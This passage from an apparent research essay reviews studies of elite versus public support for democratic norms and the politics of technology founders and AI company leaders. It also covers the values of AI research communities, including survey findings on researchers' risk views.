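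Voters with more education gave more democratic answers on every statement, and differences in income and city did not explain this. They were also the most opposed to limiting a city referendum to well-informed people, even though the rule would have favored them. Yet 76% of the highly educated in Ann Arbor and 82% in Tallahassee thought only taxpayers should vote on tax-funded projects.

McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, compared delegates to the national party conventions with the general public and found that the delegates were much more committed to democratic norms. He limited some of his conclusions about elites to normal politics in established democracies, noting that the political elite might lead the fight against existing institutions in a revolutionary crisis.

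### Why elites might be more tolerant

Education is the simplest explanation for elites' greater tolerance, but Stouffer's questions, which were mainly about atheists, socialists and Communists, may have exaggerated its effect. Letting someone speak shows tolerance only if you dislike them, and educated Americans may have disliked left-wing groups less than other Americans did. Bobo and Licari (1989) describe later research that questioned whether education makes people more tolerant at all.

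In *Why Politicians Are More Tolerant*, Sullivan, Walsh, Shamir and colleagues (1993) dealt with this problem by asking people about the groups they liked least. Even by this measure, national legislators in Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States were more tolerant than the public.

Selection explains part of the gap in tolerance between legislators and the public. Tolerant people may be more likely to enter politics and succeed in it, while very dogmatic candidates may adapt badly and lose. But differences in background, ideology and personality could not explain the whole gap in at least three of the four countries. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the rest to experience. Legislators regularly meet people they disagree with, have to compromise, and know that their opinions could become law. They felt no less threatened than the public by the groups they disliked, but were more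 willing to tolerate them. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so they could not show directly that a political career makes anyone more tolerant.

If education produces tolerance, the people who run AI companies should have plenty of it. But if tolerance comes from years of bargaining with opponents, a founder who has always controlled the company may never have learned it. Voters also can't reject a dogmatic founder the way they can reject a dogmatic politician.

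### Which elite governs

In *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism* (1991), the political scientist Paul Sniderman and four co-authors objected to comparing elites as a group with the public. They argued that elites compete for power, and that rival elites can differ from one another more than elites as a whole differ from the public.

Suppose the public averages 60 on a 100-point scale of support for civil liberties and elites average 70, but one party's leaders average 85 and the other's average 55. If the second party replaces the first in an election, the rulers' average falls by 30 points, three times the gap between elites and the public. The new rulers are also less tolerant than the public.

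*Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports that when Sniderman and his co-authors reanalyzed McClosky's data, they found that conservative elites supported democratic norms less than liberal citizens did. So even if elites are more tolerant on average, civil liberties may depend on which elites win.

### What politicians do when their party would benefit

In 2016 Senator Lindsey Graham opposed confirming a Supreme Court justice that year, and invited people to use his words against him if a Republican president tried to fill a seat in an election year. In 2020 he supported President Trump's nominee less than a month before the election. Joe Biden's position on election-year appointments also changed with the party in power. Such clear reversals are rare because the same situation seldom recurs with the parties' roles swapped. Curtis Bram designed experiments to test for this behavior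 systematically.

He began with three abstract questions from older research, including whether the majority should get its way if it votes to ban the expression of certain opinions. Large majorities of both local politicians and the public sided with minority rights, and the politicians did so more consistently. But respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and politicians are especially likely to know which answer sounds right.

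In three experiments, 486 local officials, 308 state legislators and 1,012 members of the public then answered questions about specific proposals that would weaken the minority party. One proposal would let a governor appoint everyone who draws a state's voting districts, replacing a bipartisan committee. Another would let a town's top official add new members to its governing board.

Some participants, chosen at random, read only that the politicians in control had made the proposal. The others read that their own party was in control. If people judged the proposal on its merits, this added detail should have made no difference. The table shows average support, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

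| Group | Party not named | Own party in control |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Local officials | about 0.33 | about 0.50 |
| Public | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Politicians' support rose at least as much as the public's, and Bram concludes that politicians are no more principled than the public. The results support him if being principled means applying the same rule to both parties, although some people may have trusted their own party to use the power well. He found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently.

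However, this conclusion leaves out an elite advantage in the table. State legislators liked the proposals about 0.10 less than the public did in both conditions. The comparison is rough, because the public considered four proposals and each group of politicians considered only two. The legislators may also be unrepresentative, since only 5.4% of those Bram contacted responded and a fifth of the respondents came from New Hampshire.

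Among local officials, strong ideologues reacted more than moderates, and so did officials who expected their opponents to support such proposals. Both groups of politicians greatly overestimated that support, putting it at about 70% of their opponents. Officials in closely contested counties also seemed to react more, but this could be due to chance.

The other two experiments used a clearly undemocratic policy. Another 502 local officials and 1,004 members of the public chose between pairs of imaginary futures, which differed in who won the 2024 elections, what the state did to election law and how the participant's pay changed. In some futures, the state banned every candidate of the opposing party from running for any office.

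Local officials cared more than the public about democratic rules, but also more about winning. The ban made officials 20 percentage points less likely to choose a future, and the public 8 points less likely. Members of the public objected about three times as strongly to a 20% pay cut as to the ban. Winning the presidency and Congress made officials 57 points more likely to choose a future, compared with 34 points for the public. When a future combined the ban with victory in both, officials chose it 65% of the time.

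That figure probably overstates officials' support for one-party rule. The alternative often included a lesser abuse, such as a ban on some opposing candidates, and officials may have assumed the courts would overturn a total ban.

Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) report more reassuring results in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*. They asked 534 state legislators about undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election their party had lost. On a scale from 0 to 100, the legislators' average support was 11.2, compared with 26.4 among the public. The legislators also reported less hostility toward the other party and less support for political violence.

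The two sets of results are compatible. Druckman and colleagues measured how much legislators supported undemocratic practices, and Bram measured how much politicians' support changed when their party stood to gain. Support can be low and still rise when the party benefits. The studies also asked about different practices. Every politician knows to condemn a refusal to accept defeat, but a new way of drawing districts can pass for ordinary politics.

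Druckman and colleagues also found that legislators overestimated support for undemocratic practices among the other party's voters, guessing that it would average 48.1 on the same scale. Legislators who learned the true figure expressed less support for undemocratic practices themselves, 7.8 instead of 11.3. Such corrections may not work as well outside a survey. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that they had no effect on citizens who also received competing information.

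### Leaders usually start the damage

The political scientist Larry Bartels argues in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023) that leaders, not voters, are responsible for the decline of democracy in parts of Europe. He draws on nearly two decades of data from the European Social Survey, according to Beyond the Horizon's *Book Review*. In Bartels's account, Hungarians and Poles voted for conventional conservative parties rather than for authoritarianism, and those parties then used their power to entrench themselves.

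Prothro and Grigg had noticed decades earlier that people often don't act on their undemocratic opinions. In Tallahassee, 42% of voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had run a few months before, and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg thought they might have done so if local leaders had encouraged resistance, as happened over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The political scientist James Gibson later found a similar pattern in the McCarthy era, when states with less tolerant elites passed more repressive laws and the public's views seemed to matter little.

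Bartels developed his argument for Europe, so the aftermath of the 2020 US presidential election is a useful test of it. Bright Line Watch's *The Big Lie among state legislators* covers tweets from December 2020 to February 2023, in which Republican state legislators made or endorsed false claims of election fraud more than 2,000 times. A handful of legislators and states accounted for much of this activity. Legislators' own extremism strongly predicted whether they endorsed the claims, but their constituents' ideology did not. If voters' demands had driven the claims, the legislators who repeated them most should have come from the most conservative districts.

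This supports Bartels, though tweets are only a small part of what legislators do. Voters also played a role, because many Republicans believed the claims and kept supporting the politicians who made them. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik had found in experiments that Americans often stand by their own party's candidates who break democratic rules.

Other elites stopped the attempt to overturn the result. Judges rejected Trump's lawsuits, Georgia's Republican secretary of state refused to "find" him more votes, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to throw out electoral votes. These officials had specific legal duties, while members of Congress had much more freedom, and 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject the results from at least one state.

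### When elite restraint is reliable

Elites are a fairly reliable check on public intolerance when they have little to lose by showing restraint. A senator with nothing to gain from silencing an unpopular group will probably defend its right to speak, even if most voters would not.

Elites are less reliably tolerant when they feel seriously threatened. Sullivan and colleagues found that British members of Parliament who most disliked Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army, scored an average of 16.1 for tolerance, below the scale's midpoint of 18. Members who most disliked other groups averaged 22.4. Elites can also be less protective of liberty when their own powers are at issue. In Canadian research that Sullivan and colleagues cite, political elites were less protective of civil liberties on wiretapping than the public was. Officials deciding whether AI should monitor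 private messages might likewise protect privacy less than the public would.

Self-interest can restrain leaders too, if they expect to lose power someday. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, had long called for abolishing the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. She stopped after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024, and said openly that she would have continued if Democrats had won. A party that may soon be in the minority has good reason to protect the rights of the minority. A ruling group would no longer have that reason if advanced AI gave it a permanent advantage over its rivals.

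When restraint goes against elites' interests, it has to come mainly from institutions, as Bram also concludes. In 2020, the law gave judges and election officials both a duty to follow the rules and the authority to refuse demands to break them. American AI policy has few equivalent duties or powers. Even government testing of models is voluntary, so restraint depends heavily on the executives' own values.

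## What are the politics of technology entrepreneurs and AI company leaders?

In 2017, most American technology founders were Democrats who wanted higher taxes on the rich but disliked government regulation. Since then, some of the wealthiest founders and investors have moved to the Republicans and given them very large sums, though most people who work in the industry probably have not switched. The heads of the leading AI companies have called for wider control of advanced AI, but they still make the main decisions.

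### What founders wanted in 2017

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra ran the most detailed survey of technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 691 who responded, they analyzed the roughly 600 who were US citizens or residents. Most were millionaires, and their companies most commonly had 11 to 100 employees. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public, including about 70 millionaires.

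The founders were liberal on most issues. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Most supported same-sex marriage (96%), universal health care even if it raised taxes (82%), and higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%). They were also unusually concerned for people in other countries, and 44% thought trade policy should put those people's well-being ahead of Americans'.

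On regulation, however, they resembled Republican donors. Most (82%) thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. The survey also asked people to choose among four combinations of views:

| Government should | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
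| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programs | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly but not tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

Founders were less likely than ordinary Democrats (24% versus 44%) to say they would like to live in a society where government provided nothing except defense and police, though people often call their outlook libertarian.

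Founders might therefore support generous payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, while opposing rules on how companies build it. Most of the public wants those rules, so a company leader with a typical founder's views would disagree with the public about regulation, the most important question here. But the survey mainly covers people who ran small companies in 2017, and Sam Altman or Elon Musk may not resemble them.

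### Did founders oppose regulation only out of self-interest?

Founders have a financial reason to oppose regulation of technology. Most items in the survey's regulation index concerned technology, such as Uber, drones and self-driving cars, so self-interest could explain much of the result. Broockman and colleagues argued that founders also had a predisposition to favor markets and entrepreneurs, meaning a lasting value that shapes their opinions on many issues. They tested this in several ways.

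In one experiment, researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's higher prices were fair and 96% thought the florists' were. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' were unfair. Founders had nothing to gain from expensive flowers, so this is good evidence that they really did think differently about markets.

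Another experiment varied the industry named in a question about whether government regulation "does more harm than good". The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 4, calculated from the published estimates.

| Industry in the question | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| Technology | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
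| Finance | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Broockman and colleagues emphasized that naming technology increased opposition to regulation about as much among other Democrats as among founders. But the table is weaker evidence of a general hostility to regulation among founders than they suggested. Founders were much more opposed to regulation than Democratic donors in every row, but they hardly differed from ordinary Democrats on regulating business in general and seem to have been more willing to regulate banks and drug companies.

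By contrast, on a separate question about whether regulation should increase or decrease in six industries, founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, even for finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The gap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison group combined Democratic voters with the more pro-regulation donors.

If predispositions lead people into the industry, future founders should have them before they own a company. As a last test, Broockman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates in March 2018 at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science majors, 57% chose the founders' favorite combination of high taxes and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. These computer science majors also agreed with founders about Uber and florists. On labor unions they resembled other Democrats,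 so founders may have learned to dislike unions by employing people.

Even if students anticipated their future interests, that would not explain why so many likely future millionaires among them wanted to tax millionaires. The evidence suggests that founders sincerely believed in markets and also had an interest in avoiding rules. A founder who believes in markets might resist AI regulation even when it would cost the company nothing.

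### Who moved toward the Republicans

In July 2024, Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks were among the technology figures backing Trump's campaign with large donations, according to Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024). That September, an essay in The New York Review of Books put the number of prominent supporters at about a dozen besides Musk, although some commentators had concluded that Silicon Valley had turned Republican. Nearly all of the dozen were venture capitalists, who invest mostly other people's money in start-ups.

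Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 survey, so it is unclear how far ordinary founders' politics have shifted since. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) suspected that technology elites had become more conservative about COVID-19 restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but acknowledged having no survey evidence.

Employees mostly stayed with the Democrats. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the 2024 elections, and the share was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). Such totals depend on whether Musk counts as a technology donor, since his best-known companies make cars and rockets.

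The direction of the shift can also depend on whether researchers count people or dollars. Suppose nine executives each give $1,000 to Democrats and a tenth gives $1 million to Republicans. Then 90% of the executives support Democrats, but 99% of the money goes to Republicans.

Steel (2025), in *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, found a milder version of this pattern among 97,469 directors and executives in all industries. He estimated each person's ideology from the candidates and groups they donated to. Conservatives fell from about half of the sample in 2001 to 35% in 2022, while liberals rose from about a quarter to 45%. The shift happened mainly because more liberal people replaced those who left. Technology was one of the industries that moved furthest left. Most chief executives were still conservative, and senior managers below the top ranks were the most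 liberal.

Steel extended the data through 2024 and found that the leftward movement had leveled off but not reversed. When he weighted the average by dollars instead of counting each donor equally, it leaned right throughout, and further right from about 2012. His data cover only people who donate, and some executives give to politicians they disagree with to gain influence. Even so, the data show how a few very large Republican donors can coexist with an increasingly liberal corporate elite.

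### After the 2026 elections

The largest donors became even more important in 2026. Musk gave more than $291 million to Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then promised in May 2025 to spend much less on politics. But he gave Republicans over $445 million for the midterms (Cameron, 2026, *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence*). Technology billionaires were divided, however. In the Texas Senate race, LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman supported the Democrat James Talarico, while Musk supported Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

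Talarico won, and Democrats took both houses of Congress. Musk's candidates won only one of the 21 races he funded, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Most Republicans backed by AI industry groups also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These losses show that money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, but we can't infer much from them about how money affects closer races or what politicians do in office.

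Leaders and staff at AI companies did not always agree on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's top-donating employees, however, gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). At Anthropic, employees and executives both favored politicians who support AI safeguards. Employees who donate may be more politically active than their colleagues, but companies compete hard for skilled researchers, so even a minority could make some decisions harder for an executive.

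### Why did some of them move?

Regulation is probably the best single explanation for the investors' support for Trump. Founders already agreed with Republican donors about regulation in 2017, so the investors need not have changed their minds. Their disagreement with Democrats mattered little while the Obama administration mostly left the industry alone, but became important when the Biden administration did not. If this explanation is right, the people most exposed to new rules should have moved first. Several of Trump's main supporters, including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and the Winklevoss brothers, had invested in cryptocurrency, an industry that Biden's securities regulator was pursuing in court. AI rules were a weaker reason, since Biden's 2023 executive order mainly required developers of large models to share information such as safety test results. But investors feared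 that stricter rules would follow and that only large companies could afford to comply.

Taxes may also help explain who moved. Biden proposed a minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, which would have covered gains on assets they had not sold. Andreessen called it "the final straw". The proposal would have affected very rich investors who held stakes in private companies, but almost no employees. However, it had no realistic chance of passing Congress. Founders in 2017 had also supported higher taxes on the rich, though many might have distinguished a tax on income from a tax on shares they couldn't easily sell.

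Antitrust policy is a less convincing explanation for some investors' support for Trump. Venture capitalists often make money when a large company buys a start-up, and they complained that Biden's regulators were blocking such deals. But Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had praised Biden's main antitrust enforcer, Lina Khan, and called for the breakup of Google, so an investor who cared mostly about mergers had little reason to expect better from Trump and Vance.

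Cultural conflict should have affected people regardless of what they owned. Employees went through the same arguments about race, speech and COVID-19, often in the same offices, but mostly kept giving to Democrats. Culture may still explain why particular people moved right. Musk complained of a "woke mind virus", but he also resented that Biden did not invite him to a White House event for electric car makers in 2021, so even in his case it is hard to separate culture from wounded pride.

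Leaders who mainly wanted access to government would support whoever was in power or about to be, and companies often did this. After Trump won, technology companies gave seven-figure sums to his inauguration, according to *The AI Election* (2026) by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) reported that a trade group funded by Apple, Google and others began repairing relations with Democrats in September 2025. A desire for access explains Musk's behavior poorly, since he still gave record sums to Republicans when forecasts favored the Democrats in 2026.

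Some of these people had been Republicans all along. Andreessen and Sacks supported Mitt Romney in 2012, and the investor Doug Leone was a longtime Republican donor. But most of Trump's new supporters had opposed him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2016 that he would remove a board member who donated to Trump, but in 2024 he sat beside Trump at a fundraiser.

Donations over the next few years should help show whether technology companies give mainly to gain access to politicians or to limit regulation. Tech Oversight counted 136 races in 2026 with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and these advertisements mostly helped Democrats' campaigns. If access matters most, companies will give more to the Democrats who now control Congress, but if regulation matters most, they will keep funding Republicans, or Democrats who oppose strict rules. Industry groups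 have already started funding such Democrats in primaries.

### What AI company heads have written about who should govern AI

The heads of the five leading American AI developers have each said that someone other than themselves should have authority over advanced AI. Their companies have only partly acted in line with these statements.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee the most powerful systems, and wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI. That month, Altman also asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead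 in AI. In May 2025, after talks with two state attorneys general, OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from the control of its founding nonprofit.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written most directly about the danger of people like himself. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power. He has also argued that democracies should work together to keep a lead over autocracies. Amodei has spent money to promote public regulation, including $1 million for a political group that supports it (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Critics such as Sacks accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons was costly, which makes it better evidence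 of conviction than an essay. The refusal also meant that an unelected company overruled an elected government on military policy.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested combining an international research center, an inspection agency and something like the United Nations. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, he and a colleague wrote in an accompanying post that democracies should lead AI development. Hassabis's opinions may have less influence than the other leaders' because he works for Google. DeepMind negotiated for years for more independence from its parent company but failed to get it.

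In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that publishing models for anyone to run would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. He controls Meta through a majority of its shareholder votes. Meta and Google try to influence the public authorities that might constrain them. They and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money that outside groups raised for California's 2026 legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

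In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI models. The letter said that decisions about developing such models "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Earlier that month, Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all signed the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026, but none has given a public body the power to veto a launch. Like the voters Prothro and Grigg interviewed, their leaders seem to find a principle easier to support than its application. Some may sincerely want a public authority but refuse to slow down while rivals continue. Supporting a specific binding law when it could pass would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than supporting the general idea.

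### Do an owner's politics reach the product?

If an AI company leader's politics affect what the company's models write, they could influence millions of people. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for such an effect in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia, using a separate AI model to estimate whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals.

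In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republican politicians but only 53% of Democratic ones. Koch and Posztos found that the difference between the two sites depended on each politician's voting record in Congress. Grokipedia's biographies described conservative politicians in more conservative terms and very liberal ones in more liberal terms, so the distance between the two groups was about twice as large as on Wikipedia.

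They describe this as stretching the political spectrum rather than favoring a party, but their estimates also imply some tilt to the right. For a politician exactly in the center of the voting scale, Grokipedia's biography was 0.067 to the right of Wikipedia's. The shift would be about 0.16 to the right for a Republican at 0.4, but only about 0.05 to the left for a Democrat at −0.5. The direction changes at about −0.3, so biographies of moderate Democrats also shift right. But Wikipedia may have its own bias, and the method can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing their views.

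Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favored the candidates Musk supported. Its biographies of the 27 Republicans in races where his political group spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no sign that Musk used Grokipedia to help particular candidates. The general tilt could reflect his wishes, his staff's choices or the way language models usually write about politicians. Comparing Grokipedia's biographies with ones written by other companies' models would help distinguish these explanations.

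## What do the communities that build AI value, and how could it leave a mark?

Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry mainly about how people will use it. Some staff at the leading companies hold more unusual views, including that AI could kill everyone, and that their own company should build it first because rivals would be less careful. These beliefs influenced how founders set up the companies and what the companies research, but have had less influence when a large contract or the company's competitive position was at stake.

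### What the movements believe

The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. Rationalists try to correct their own biases and to believe things only as strongly as the evidence warrants. Many accept Yudkowsky's argument that an AI much more capable than people would probably harm them, because very few of its possible goals include human welfare. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that such an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, so that its programmers could not impose their own values. He and Nate Soares called for an international ban on superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

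Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with their money and time. Many began with global poverty and moved to AI because of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that future people matter, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that people alive today can affect their lives. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate such a small change in risk, or that it is a loss when someone never comes to exist. MacAskill also warns against locking in today's values, including his own, and wants many moral views to keep competing.

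Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome aging and the limits of human intelligence. Their *Transhumanist Declaration*, first written in 1998, acknowledges serious risks from new technology and responsibilities to future generations. It leaves decisions about enhancement to individuals.

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. Their best-known text, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that if AI is slowed, people will die whom it could have saved, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". Andreessen wants markets to decide what gets built, and lists "existential risk" among the ideas he calls enemies. But like the longtermists, he hopes for a much larger population, with 50 billion or more people on Earth and others on new planets.

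Published papers give some idea of what academic machine learning researchers reward. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The papers mostly justified their projects by performance, novelty or efficiency. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. All the papers came out before 2020, when one of the conferences began asking for statements about social impact.

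### Do they form one ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that most of these movements belong together. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early, mostly libertarian form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superintelligent AI to transform the world, and cosmists hope that intelligent life will merge with machines and spread through space.

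Gebru and Torres point to the members, funders and history that the movements share. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited the eugenicists' wish to perfect humanity and now pursue it by trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They consider this bad engineering as well as bad politics, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They would prefer developers to build systems for specific purposes.

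People who worry about extinction from AI considered the label unfair, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) records their complaint that it conflates distinct ideas. In 2023, the transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that transhumanists range from libertarians to socialists, and that the critics were arguing by association. Huxley's views on eugenics don't show that it is wrong to reduce the risk of extinction.

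Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about the history of these movements than about what their members want now. Members did help found and fund the leading AI companies. But Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop superhuman AI, and Andreessen thinks that stopping it would kill people. Torres regards accelerationism as a variant of the same bundle, but we can't use a category that includes both men to predict what someone will say about the most important decision in AI policy. Both men do expect AI to transform the world soon, which many academics doubt.

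### What surveys of researchers show

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that few think like Yudkowsky or Andreessen. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in summer 2024. They report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. The table compares their answers with those from British surveys of the public in 2023.

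| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Researchers and the public disagreed much less about harms than about benefits. Both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three harms.

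Scientists who are optimistic about AI may also see high risks in it. O’Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists (8% response rate), in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

The last row of the table is misleading because a quarter of the public answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, roughly half of each group wanted explicit permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a much larger gap in 2025, when 31% of 76 practitioners but only 4% of 212 members of the public accepted training on copyrighted work without consent. Its participants were recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, so its results are weaker evidence. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, 25% of industry researchers and 20% of the public would let companies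 train on anything publicly available.

When the UCL team asked researchers for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share was the same in universities and industry. Another 4% named alignment and control. These figures measure priorities, so someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still worry most about propaganda.

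In a 2022 survey by the group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers' typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The typical estimate rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause was humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they have worked out its probability.

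About half of the UCL respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and these researchers were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reported that four in ten respondents overall opposed developing it that fast, while 29% were in favor. A majority thought industry had too much influence over research priorities, but most did not want to hand that influence to voters. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in how AI is used rather than in what researchers build. They also tended to think of the public as lacking knowledge.

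### Staff at the leading companies

Nobody has published a representative survey of the people who build the most advanced models. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has invited employees of six developers to take an anonymous survey. For now, the evidence comes from interviews and from people who choose to speak publicly.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, suggests that company researchers and academics view AI that improves itself differently. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed it, with encouragement from their superiors, while academics were consistently skeptical. The company researchers may know more about what the newest models can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' culture.

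In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. In a copy of the list of signers that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28, 533 of the 1,134 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google employs far more people than Anthropic or OpenAI, so the statement appears to represent Anthropic's staff much better than Google's.

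Some senior staff go much further than the statement. Nolan reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most influence over these models hold views furthest from those of the ordinary researcher, who worries about misuse and jobs.

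### From beliefs to institutions

A community's values have the most lasting effect when its members write them into a company's rules. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company has the power to elect most of the board. These arrangements matter only if someone is willing and able to enforce them.

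These movements gained an early role in the companies by funding them. Open Philanthropy, then the largest foundation linked to effective altruism, committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its director joined the board. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Money is now starting to flow the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of them soon to be extremely rich, are looking for causes to support, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. A few thousand people could decide which research on AI's dangers gets funded, with no election or public agency involved.

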